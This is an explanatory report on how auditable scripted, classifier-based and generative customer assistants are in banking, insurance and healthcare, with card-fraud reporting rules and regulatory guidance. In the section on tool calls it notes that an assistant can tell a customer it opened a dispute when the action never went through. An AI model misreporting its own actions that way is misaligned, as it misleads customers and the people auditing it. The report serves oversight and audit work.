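# Auditing customer assistants in banking, insurance and healthcare: what is lost when scripts give way to generative AI

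## Three kinds of customer assistant and what could be proved about each

A customer assistant is a program that answers customers' questions in a chat window, in an app or over the phone. Some assistants also act on requests, such as by freezing a card or opening an insurance claim. Banks have offered text-based assistants, or chatbots, since the mid-2010s, largely to save on staff, and insurers and health services have them too. In its June 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, estimated that more than 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The agency also found that all ten of the largest US commercial banks had chatbots.

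For most of their history, customer assistants could send only sentences that people had written. A bank could print the script, have a lawyer approve it and run it again a year later. Firms are now moving to assistants built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes its own replies, so customers can ask in their own words and get an answer fitted to their case, but these assistants are harder to audit. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what it did, whether that was allowed and who was responsible. A bank needs this evidence because a compliance officer, regulator, ombudsman or court will eventually ask for it.

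Assistants come in three main designs. A scripted bot follows a decision tree or keyword rules and can send only prewritten replies. A retrieval-template bot uses a trained classifier to predict what the customer wants (the intent), then fetches a fixed, approved reply. A generative assistant uses a large language model to compose the reply word by word. To see how they differ, suppose a customer asks a bank how long they have to report a card payment they did not make.

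### The correct answer

In the UK, regulation 74 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* entitles customers to redress for a payment only if they notify the bank "without undue delay" on becoming aware of it, and no later than 13 months after the debit date. A customer who reports the payment within 13 months can therefore still be too late if they delayed after finding out about it. A late customer keeps the claim if the bank failed to provide the information about the payment that the regulations require.

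The type of card matters as well. In its original text, Regulation 64 (*Application of this Part in the case of consumer credit agreements*) removes the 13-month limit for refunds of unauthorised payments that draw on a regulated credit line, as ordinary credit card payments do. To answer carefully, a UK assistant must first establish whether the card was debit or credit.

Customers lose money because of this rule. In *DRN 5246888*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, a Lloyds customer disputed payments made in November 2022. He first reported them in February 2024, about 15 months later, and the ombudsman did not uphold his complaint, citing regulation 74.

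Reporting within the 13 months does not guarantee a refund either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned a Frenchman who disputed daily withdrawals from his account between March and May 2017, made with a card he said he had never received. He reported them almost two months after the first one. The court held that customers who know of an unauthorised payment can lose the refund by delaying, even within the 13 months. If someone has misused a card, customers lose the refund only if they delayed intentionally or through gross negligence, and only for the payments they reported late. The case arose under a 2007 EU directive that sets the same two time limits as the UK regulation. An assistant that replies "You have 13 months" gives the correct number, but a customer who relies on that answer could still lose the refund.

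American debit cards follow a different scheme, set out in the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss bears at most $50 of the unauthorised transfers; after that the cap rises to $500. In an example from the CFPB's official commentary, a card goes missing on Monday, its owner finds out on Wednesday, and the $50 cap holds until midnight on Friday. In another, from Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a thief spends $35 and the customer reports in time, so the bank may charge the customer the $35. Customers also have 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer that appears on a statement, counted from the day the bank sends it. If they miss that deadline, they are liable for later transfers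 that the bank can show a timely report would have prevented. The bank must extend all these periods if extenuating circumstances caused the delay.

The EU's outer limit is about to change to 18 months under the agreed text of a new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament's second reading was still to come, so the new limit was not yet law.

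A short, safe reply from a UK bank about a debit card would be, "Tell us as soon as you notice the payment, and in any case within 13 months of the date it left your account."

### How a scripted bot replies

In a menu-based assistant, the customer presses a series of buttons, such as "Cards", then "A payment I don't recognise", then "How long do I have to report it?" Each press moves the program to the next point in a tree that someone at the bank drew. The branch ends in a stored reply, perhaps with a reference number and the date the legal department approved it. If the bank wants to treat credit cards differently, someone adds a menu that asks which card it was, and anyone who opens the tree can see that condition.

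Some scripted bots search typed messages for keywords. One rule might send the same stored reply whenever a message contains "fraud" or "unauthorised". A customer who types "someone's been at my account" uses neither word, so the bot sends its default reply, often a request to rephrase.

### How a retrieval-template bot replies

Here the customer types freely and a classifier replaces the keyword list. To build the classifier, a bank might have staff label 20,000 old customer messages, each with one of 150 intents, such as "unrecognised payment" or "dispute with a shop". Training then adjusts the classifier's weights (its internal numbers) until it reproduces most of the labels. Given a new message such as "There's £42 gone to a shop I've never heard of", the classifier computes a probability for each intent, perhaps 0.81 for "unrecognised payment" and 0.12 for "dispute with a shop". Ordinary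 code then picks the most probable intent, checks that its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and fetches the template for that intent.

The customer receives the exact sentence that the legal department approved, but nobody wrote the rule for choosing it. That rule is a learned policy, meaning a rule for what to say or do next that is set by training. Suppose another customer writes "My gym took £42 after I cancelled", and the classifier gives 0.55 to an unrecognised payment and 0.41 to a dispute with a shop. The bot then sends the approved fraud template, which may be the wrong reply because the customer's dispute may be with the gym. An engineer can read both probabilities in the log, but the weights contain no written explanation of why one was higher.

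The CFPB divided chatbots into rule-based and "more complex" ones, with no separate category for this design. Its examples show how mixed the complex group was by 2023. Capital One had trained the algorithms behind its bot, Eno, on real customer conversations, while Wells Fargo had announced a bot that would use language models to process what customers typed. Knowing only that a product "uses AI" is therefore little help to a buyer judging how well it can be audited. The buyer also needs to know whether the trained part selects a reply or writes one.

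### How a generative assistant replies

The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the bank's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the customer's new message. It then cuts this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. The model scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it would continue the text, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and has the model score the vocabulary again. A 30-word reply takes about 40 rounds.

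A setting called temperature controls how far chance enters into each pick. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the reply so far ends in "no later than" and only three continuations have any real chance: "13" with a score of 5, "18" with 3 and "60" with 2. (The scores are invented, but the wrong numbers are plausible, since the training data may well include text about the new EU rule and the American one.) At a temperature of 1, "13" has a probability of 84%, so roughly one reply in six gives the customer a wrong figure. The error rate falls to about one in fifty at a temperature of 0.5 and rises above one in three at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, although even this does not guarantee identical answers in practice.

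Most banks would use document retrieval for such a figure rather than rely on what the model absorbed in training. Before the model starts, a search program looks through the bank's own policies and help pages and pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model then uses these passages to write a reply, whereas a retrieval-template bot sends the retrieved text itself. With the correct passage in the prompt, the score for "13" might rise from 5 to 10, which at a temperature of 1 would reduce the error rate to about one in 800. That is a large improvement, but a bank that gets 10,000 such questions a year would still send about a dozen wrong figures. The search can also return the wrong text, such as the credit-card page or last year's version of the policy.

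The model can also make a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs, such as a request for the type of the card ending in 4471. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. In the card example, tool calls could check whether the card was debit or credit, fetch the debit date and work out the last day for reporting. They could also block the card and open a dispute.

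Once an assistant can act, its statements about its actions need checking too. "I've opened a dispute for you" is a string of tokens, and a model can produce it whether or not the tool call went through. People fail in the same way. One complaint in the CFPB report came from a customer whom a bank's chat service had promised a dispute and a conditional credit within 48 hours. No dispute appeared in online banking, and a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened one. (The complaint mentions "agents", who may well have been human.)

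### Six properties an auditor would want

*Deploying banking chatbots* (Jotterand, 2024), a commentary for a Swiss banking-law centre, describes the older, expert-written systems as predictable but sometimes not very useful, and the generative ones as statistical and so sometimes unpredictable or wrong. "Predictable" covers several things that a bank may need to prove separately. The table splits them into six assurance properties and shows how well each design meets them without extra controls.

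| Property | Scripted bot | Retrieval-template bot | Generative assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved wording**: someone approved in advance every sentence a customer can receive | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Coverage**: testers can list and test every path through the system | Yes | Partly: every reply, but not every message that leads to it | No |
| **Repeatability**: the same input in the same state gives the same answer | Yes | Yes, for a given version of the classifier | Not by default |
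| **Complete record**: an investigator can reconstruct a conversation and trust the record | Yes, if the firm protects its transcripts and keeps old scripts | Yes, if the firm also keeps old classifiers and their scores | Only with much fuller logging |
| **Traceable cause**: an investigator can trace an answer to the rule or source that produced it | Yes | Partly: to the template and the intent, but not to a reason for the intent | No |
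| **Change control**: behaviour changes only when the responsible firm has approved a change | Yes, if no supplier can edit the script alone | Yes, on the same condition | Not by default, if a supplier hosts the model |

A lawyer who approves a script's exact wording can catch omissions that a check for key facts would miss. "You have 13 months" and "Tell us as soon as you notice the payment, and in any case within 13 months" contain the same number, so a check for the number alone would pass both. A lawyer would strike out the first because it omits the instruction to report the payment promptly. A generative assistant can produce either version, along with many others that no lawyer has seen.

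Several entries depend more on the firm than on the design. A simple chatbot needs a smaller record, but the firm still has to keep it. A bank that overwrites its script every month and keeps no old versions cannot show what a customer read last spring. For a scripted bot, the version of the script and the customer's clicks are enough to rebuild the conversation. For a generative assistant, the firm also needs the standing instructions, the retrieved passages, the exact model and its settings, and every tool call with its result. An assistant that acts through tools is an agent, and auditing an agent requires meeting five conditions, which are covered under "Keep a record that can settle a dispute".

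Even a scripted bot lacks change control if its supplier can edit the tree without asking. Outside companies often supply the technology behind bank chatbots, including the simple ones. The CFPB named Kasisto as a supplier to JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, and Interactions as a supplier to Citibank. The designs differ in what a single change affects. When the EU limit moves to 18 months, a bank there can edit one stored reply in a scripted bot, or one template in a retrieval-template bot, and compare the text before and after. With a generative assistant, the bank replaces a policy document, but the older figure stays in whatever the model learned in training, so the bank has to test whether the new document prevails. Retraining a classifier falls somewhere between these cases, because it leaves every template unchanged but can change how thousands of messages are routed at once.

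The middle column also shows that the losses began before language models arrived. A bank that moved from keyword rules to a trained classifier lost part of coverage and part of traceable cause, but may barely have noticed because the replies themselves had not changed. A generative assistant weakens traceable cause further. An investigator can find out which passages the prompt contained, but this does not prove that the model drew its sentence from them, because it might have written the same words without them.

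### Counting the paths

Coverage shrinks most when generative AI replaces a script. A scripted bot with three levels of menus, with four options per menu, has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths. At a minute per path, one person can read them all in a little over an hour. If the bot has "back" buttons, the number of possible journeys is unlimited, but the tester still only has to check that each of the 84 choices across 21 menus leads somewhere sensible.

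If a customer can open the conversation by typing any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible first messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10²⁰ messages remain. At a million tests a second, a bank would need about three million years to test every possible first message, without testing any of the customer's later replies.

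A keyword bot can be tested completely even though it accepts the same 10⁹⁴ messages. If its script checks 30 keywords in a fixed order and acts on the first match, every possible message falls into one of 31 groups, one for each keyword and one for no match. The written rule shows exactly where each group begins and ends, so 31 tests cover them all. A classifier with 150 intents also sorts messages into groups, but its weights determine the boundaries, and a tester can only probe for them with samples. Someone can still read all 150 of its reply templates. A generative assistant has no such list, since there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, and two customers who ask the same thing may receive different ones.

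Testing a generative assistant therefore means sampling from what it might do and estimating how often it goes wrong. That can be good evidence that the error rate is below, say, one in a thousand, but it can't establish that errors never happen, which the owner of a 64-path script could do by testing every path.

### Where scripted bots fail customers

The guarantee that a scripted assistant will never say something covers only sentences outside its script. It does not help a customer whose problem is also outside the script, and the CFPB's 2023 report is largely about such customers. Much of the industry then used at least simple rule-based bots, and the agency used public complaints to describe how these and other chatbots failed.

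Customers commonly complained about what the CFPB, in a blog post accompanying the report, called "rudimentary, circular answers" that pointed them to lists of frequently asked questions. One customer had already read the bank's list and found that it did not fit their problem, but the chatbot returned the same entries. Another wanted to contest a debt with a collector. The chat repeated the same questions and ended each round by telling the person to log in, which they could not do because they had no account with the company.

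Other customers could not get past the chatbot to reach a person. The agency called the worst cases "doom loops" and attributed them to problems the chatbot could not handle. One credit card holder whose payment was due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant, could not reach anyone who would take the payment, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit report.

Unrecognised disputes are the failure closest to the card example. US banks have legal duties once a customer disputes a transaction. The CFPB warned that chatbots, and staff who must keep to a script, may start the dispute process only if the customer uses particular words or phrasings. The agency thought this was especially hard on people with limited English. Even when a bot did recognise a dispute, it might only repeat the account data that the customer was disputing.

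Complaints come from people for whom something went wrong, so they show that these failures occur but give little indication of how often. Many also don't specify what kind of bot was involved. The report quotes a survey in which 80% of people who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human afterwards, but it took those figures from a press article. It also criticised generative chatbots for inaccuracy, based on tests of models from 2022 and early 2023, which are a poor guide to the error rates of current ones. Its criticism of scripts is less outdated, because decision trees work the same way now as they did then.

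The CFPB's chatbot report was never binding, and it is now a weaker guide to what the regulator expects. According to an endnote, it is not intended to impose obligations or interpret the law. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents (NCLC, 2025). As of June 2026, the chatbot report was not on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but a data security circular that it cites was. In the press release announcing the report, the CFPB urged banks not to make chatbots their main service channel where these clearly could not meet customers' needs. That press release and the blog post now carry "archived" banners warning that they may be outdated.

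The CFPB's own position is uncertain. A federal judge froze its planned mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a review of changes in the bureau's priorities and workforce. A bank can still use the 2023 report as a list of known failures, but it would be unwise to read it as a forecast of what US examiners will check.

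A scripted bot with all six properties could have produced most of these failures. If the debt collector's loop came from a script, coverage meant that anyone who read the paths in the tree could have found it. Either nobody checked, or the people who did accepted it. Missing paths are harder to find, because a list of everything a bot can do doesn't show which customer requests it can't handle. To find those, a bank has to read what customers typed just before they gave up.

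In the card example, a good record can count against the bank. Under the US rule, customers have given notice once they have taken the steps reasonably necessary to provide the relevant information, whether or not a particular employee receives it, and they may do so in writing. Typing "there's a payment here I didn't make" plausibly qualifies, even if the bot replies with a link to a help page. The transcript would then prove that the customer reported in time and that the bank did nothing. Article 53 of the coming EU regulation, in the Council of the EU's text, addresses this dead end by requiring banks to keep a free means of reporting a lost, stolen or misused card available at all times, with human support at least during business hours.

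## Find out what evidence regulators ask for

The law on unauthorised card payments applies to a bank whatever software answers its customers. Most of what regulators have written about AI supplements such law with guidance, examination questions and opinions, and much of it has little or no legal force. These documents deal mainly with the system as a whole: its purpose, who is responsible for it, and how the firm tests and monitors it. A bank could satisfy nearly all of them and still be unable to show what its assistant told a customer in a particular conversation.

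### US model guidance excludes scripts and generative AI

Since 2011, large US banks have organised their controls over statistical models around a federal document on model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, named after the letter in which the Federal Reserve circulated it. The other two regulators are the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

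The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a scripted bot, which estimates nothing when a customer presses "Cards" and then "A payment I don't recognise". Footnote 3 separately excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so the guidance doesn't cover a generative assistant either.

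The classifier in a retrieval-template bot may fall within the definition. It applies a statistical method to a message and produces numbers, such as the 0.81 for "unrecognised payment" in the earlier example, and the agencies confirm that their principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. But the definition now includes the word "complex", which the 2011 version did not, and a bank might argue that a small classifier with 150 intents is too simple to count. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes. The templates and the code that fetches them fall outside the definition in any case.

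The case is harder when a bank, instead of training a classifier, uses a large language model to pick one intent from a list of 150 and then sends the approved template. The customer sees no generated text, but a generative model selects the template. The footnote does not define "generative AI", so the bank has to decide whether the term refers to the technology or its use. The cautious course is to treat the model like the classifier it replaces, because it can make the same mistake (sending the wrong template) with the same consequences.

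A bank may need to do little work on a classifier even if it counts as a model. The agencies tie the effort to materiality, which depends on how much the bank relies on the model's output and for what purpose. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may just list it and watch for changes that would make it material. That might be reasonable for a classifier that sorts questions about branch opening hours, but it is harder to defend for one that recognises fraud reports. If such a classifier misses 3% of 200,000 reports a year, 6,000 customers trying to report fraud get some other reply.

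For a material classifier, the guidance describes work that a bank's model validators already know:

- a clear statement of purpose before development starts
- tests on messages held back from training, and on messages from a later period
- "outcomes analysis", which here could mean comparing the predicted intent with what staff eventually found the customer wanted
- monitoring after release, since customers' wording and the bank's products change
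- "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have the standing to get the model changed

This recovers some of change control and, through sampling, part of coverage. It also bears on traceable cause, since the agencies mention interpretability measures as one way to check that a model's design is sound. It does little for the other three properties. For instance, the passage on documentation covers continuity of operations and the tracking of recommendations, exceptions and fixes, so a bank can have excellent documentation in this sense and still have no transcript of a particular chat.

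The guidance also has little legal force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism (a formal finding that a bank has to answer). They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Footnote 3's only instruction for generative assistants is that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to tools the guidance does not cover. The bank has to choose the controls and be ready to explain its choice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites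 comments and creates no duty. The bulletin also withdrew the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, which had been OCC examiners' manual on the subject.

### What US examiners ask anyway

Tolomia (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on three people with knowledge of the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination, both in writing and in person. The agencies treated this mainly as fact-finding and had not mandated particular practices. Their questions focused on higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, so an assistant that only answers questions would probably get less attention.

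On 4 November 2026, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a supervisory framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", or SI. The agency took the term from an executive order and uses it to mean the technologies that it previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential. In the framework, the OCC (2026) includes customer service among the uses that examiners may look at, and notes that the document applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance did not cover.

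The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, however simple or sophisticated the technology. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. A bank therefore can't assume that regulators won't ask about a scripted bot because it has no trained model. A script that can block a card or move money may pose more risk than a generative assistant that can do neither.

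The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Some closely resemble the six properties. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down before release what the system is and is not designed to do, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review it or suspend it. For the card assistant, this document would list four functions: checking the card type, fetching the debit date, blocking the card and opening a dispute. It would also state that the assistant can't issue refunds. The bank would revise the document after any material change, which gives an auditor a baseline for change control.

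The framework's components on human control and monitoring also apply directly to generative replies. The framework distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where a person approves an output before anyone uses it, from human-on-the-loop control, where a person monitors the system and can step in. A bank with thousands of chats a day can't have staff approve each reply, so it will rely on monitoring for ordinary questions and keep approval for actions that are hard to undo. Morrison Foerster report that a bank's monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The earlier example's one wrong deadline in 800 replies would still give an excellent average of 99.9% in a monthly report.

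The OCC also accepts that generative systems vary in their answers. Its approach to model risk lets a bank adapt the scope and frequency of its checks to a system's non-determinism, its rate of change, and its dependence on models that a supplier keeps updating. A bank is therefore not at fault merely because it can't make its assistant give repeatable answers, but it will have to explain what it does instead. The assurance heading concerns evidence that the controls continue to work, and covers testing, documentation and auditability, supplier risk, and internal audit.

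None of this binds. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new regulatory expectations and no enforceable standards, and its language is full of "may" and "could". Even so, Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported for Reuters that banks typically comply closely with documents of this kind. A bank that ignored a list of questions its examiner was holding would be taking an odd risk. (The OCC drafted the framework with help from AI, then had a person review, edit and approve it, so the document went through a human-in-the-loop control of its own.)

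State supervisors moved earlier. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to its press release as carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that states supervise about 79% of US banks and describes the framework's contents as questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The framework includes the generative systems that federal model guidance leaves out, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and giving banks expectations for documenting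 how they use it.

State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A state examiner with a prepared list of questions can therefore review the same generative assistant as a federal examiner whose model guidance excludes it. Such a bank would do well to prepare answers to the state's questions.

The most detailed list comes from the Treasury Department. In February, the department issued an AI lexicon and a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, 2026). The framework contains 230 control objectives, which state what a firm's controls should achieve. It is voluntary, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), predicts that examiners will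 use it to structure their questions, as they did with earlier information security standards. The law firm expects examiners to ask where a control is implemented and who owns it, then to request test evidence and track repairs. It advises on such frameworks, so it has a commercial reason to predict this, but the state playbook's questions and document lists are consistent with its prediction.

Suppose one objective is that the bank recognises every customer who reports an unauthorised payment. A weak answer would be a policy paper saying that the assistant has instructions to take fraud seriously. A better answer would give details an examiner can check. It would identify the program that scans each conversation and opens a dispute, and name the head of card disputes as its owner. It would also state that last month's test used 500 differently worded reports, that the program missed four,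 and that a fix for those four is due on a stated date.

### Brokers, and banks outside the US

US stockbrokers face a binding rule that comes close to requiring approved wording. FINRA, the industry body that regulates them, reminded firms in a 2024 notice that its existing rules apply to chatbots and generative AI. Rule 2210 generally requires a qualified supervisor, called a principal, to approve a written communication before use if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages that go to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve individually.

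The rule affects scripted and generative assistants differently. A stored reply about a fund's fees, sent to thousands of customers, reaches more than 25 people, so a principal approves it in advance. A generative assistant might word the same information in a thousand slightly different ways, each for one customer. If every version counts as correspondence, the firm doesn't need advance approval but has to supervise text that nobody saw before it was sent. If regulators instead treat the versions as one communication, no principal could have approved it in its final form. A broker would be wise to agree on the classification with its compliance department before release, and to keep recommendations and product descriptions in approved templates.

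FINRA's December 2025 oversight report also comes closer than most documents to recommending a complete record. Its suggested practices for generative AI include logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. The report creates no new requirements, but brokers do have binding duties to keep business communications. The section "Keep a record that can settle a dispute" covers retention.

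In the UK, by contrast, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of banks and insurers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The most important of these for a customer assistant is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, give them information they can understand and use in time, and monitor whether they get those outcomes.

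The Duty would cover the incomplete reply in the card example, "You have 13 months". A bank that monitored outcomes properly would look for customers who asked the assistant about the deadline and later had a claim refused because of delay. The Duty does not prescribe how to do this with a generative assistant or how many conversations to check. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' approach as "wait and see" and asked the FCA for practical guidance on AI and consumer protection by the end of the year.

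In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued a circular specifically on generative AI that deals with customers. The HKMA told banks to keep a human in the loop during early deployment, to tell customers that they are using generative AI and what its limits are, and to let them opt out where practicable. The circular is not legislation, but the HKMA expects the banks it supervises to follow it. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed broader guidelines that cover generative AI and agents. Financial firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and control its testing, monitoring and changes. Breaching guidelines is not an offence in Singapore, but how well a firm follows them can affect the supervisor's assessment of its risk.

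### Insurers

US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its model bulletin of December 2023 calls for insurers to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI, covering governance, testing, documentation and suppliers. A model bulletin has no force until a state issues its own version, as about half have. Even then, it mainly explains how existing insurance law, such as the ban on unfair claims practices, applies to AI. Its most practical part is probably the list of documents a regulator may request in an investigation.

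The NAIC then drafted an AI evaluation supplement, a set of questionnaires for state examiners, which twelve states agreed to pilot in 2026. The four exhibits in the 2025 draft covered how much AI an insurer used and for what, how the insurer governed it, how its high-risk systems worked, and what data went into them. An insurer with a customer assistant would expect to list it in the first exhibit and describe its oversight in the second. Whether the insurer had to give more detail would depend on whether the assistant counted as high-risk. Telling a customer that a claim is not worth making is closer to a claims decision than explaining what a policy covers, even if the insurer never meant the assistant to make such decisions.

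In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance. Addressed to national supervisors, it explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which include most customer assistants. It creates no new duties. The opinion covers record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and data governance, all in proportion to the risk. Unusually, it also mentions reproducibility, through records of the data and the modelling methods. Those records would help an insurer rebuild a pricing model it had trained itself, but they are less useful for an assistant built on a supplier's language model, because the insurer holds neither the training data nor the weights.

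### Health services

How a health assistant is regulated depends mostly on its intended purpose. US law excludes software for administrative support, such as booking or billing, from the definition of a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions can also be exempt, but only if it is for health professionals and meets further conditions. A patient-facing assistant that offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment fits neither exemption, so it may well be a device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

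On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI in mental-health devices. The agency had authorised no such device at the time. The panel discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression, then variants such as one sold without a prescription. The FDA asked the panel what evidence a maker should provide before sale, what the maker should monitor afterwards and which risks needed controls. The committee's advice does not bind the agency. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support and on general wellness products, which helps makers judge whether their software counts as a device.

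If an assistant is a medical device, the evidence requirements are binding and much heavier than in banking. The maker has to validate the design against its intended use, investigate complaints and report serious harm. A significant change may also need new authorisation, unless it falls within a pre-approved plan, which "Control changes to the assistant" explains. A clinic could therefore run two assistants on the same language model and need a full technical file for the FDA for the one that advises on symptoms, but nothing for the one that takes bookings. If a patient describes chest pain to the booking assistant, the clinic has to show that the assistant hands the patient over instead of giving advice, because advice would take it outside its stated purpose.

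The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also starts from intended purpose, and in February 2025 it published guidance on when digital mental-health products count as devices. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Health software in the English NHS must also meet two clinical safety standards, one for the manufacturer and one for the organisation that deploys it. Both require a hazard log, which lists ways the system could harm a patient and the controls on each, and a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These standards apply to both scripted bots and generative assistants. However, a generative assistant has no list of scripted paths to check for hazards, so the clinical safety officer has to build the log from imagined and observed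 failures.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across all three sectors. Article 50 requires providers to design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It helps customers decide how far to rely on a reply, but it gives an auditor no evidence about whether the reply was correct.

The Act's logging duty covers only high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that the provider and the firm using them can spot risks and monitor their operation. The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, or triage emergency patients. An assistant that explains how to report a card payment is not on the list, but if a bank also lets it assess loan applicants,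 that function would be.

As passed in 2024, the Act set its rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Firms should check the Act's consolidated text before planning around these dates.

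### Where the six properties appear

| Document | Assistants it reaches | Legal force | Properties it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and other agencies, model guidance | Classifiers in retrieval-template bots | Not enforceable | Coverage by sampling; partly traceable cause and change control |
| OCC examiner framework | Mainly generative and agentic | Not enforceable, but examiners use it | Coverage by sampling; change control; partly complete record |
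| FINRA Rule 2210 | All | Binding | Approved wording, for text that reaches many investors |
| FINRA oversight report | Generative | Suggestions | Complete record; change control |
| UK Consumer Duty | All | Binding | None directly; requires monitoring of customer outcomes |
| EIOPA opinion | AI in insurance outside the high-risk class | Not binding on firms | Complete record; traceable cause; partly repeatability |
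| US medical device law | Assistants with a medical purpose | Binding | Coverage by sampling; change control |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Assistants that perform a listed use | Binding once in application | Complete record, in the form of event logs |

These documents hardly mention repeatability, perhaps because regulators worry more about whether an answer was acceptable than about whether the assistant would give the same answer again. Investigators will still want repeatability, because it is hard to test a fix for a fault they can't reproduce.

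### Whether existing principles are enough

Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules, but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC's framework similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. On this view, giving a customer the wrong deadline is a compliance failure whether a clerk, a script or a language model does it, and banks have long managed such failures. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*.

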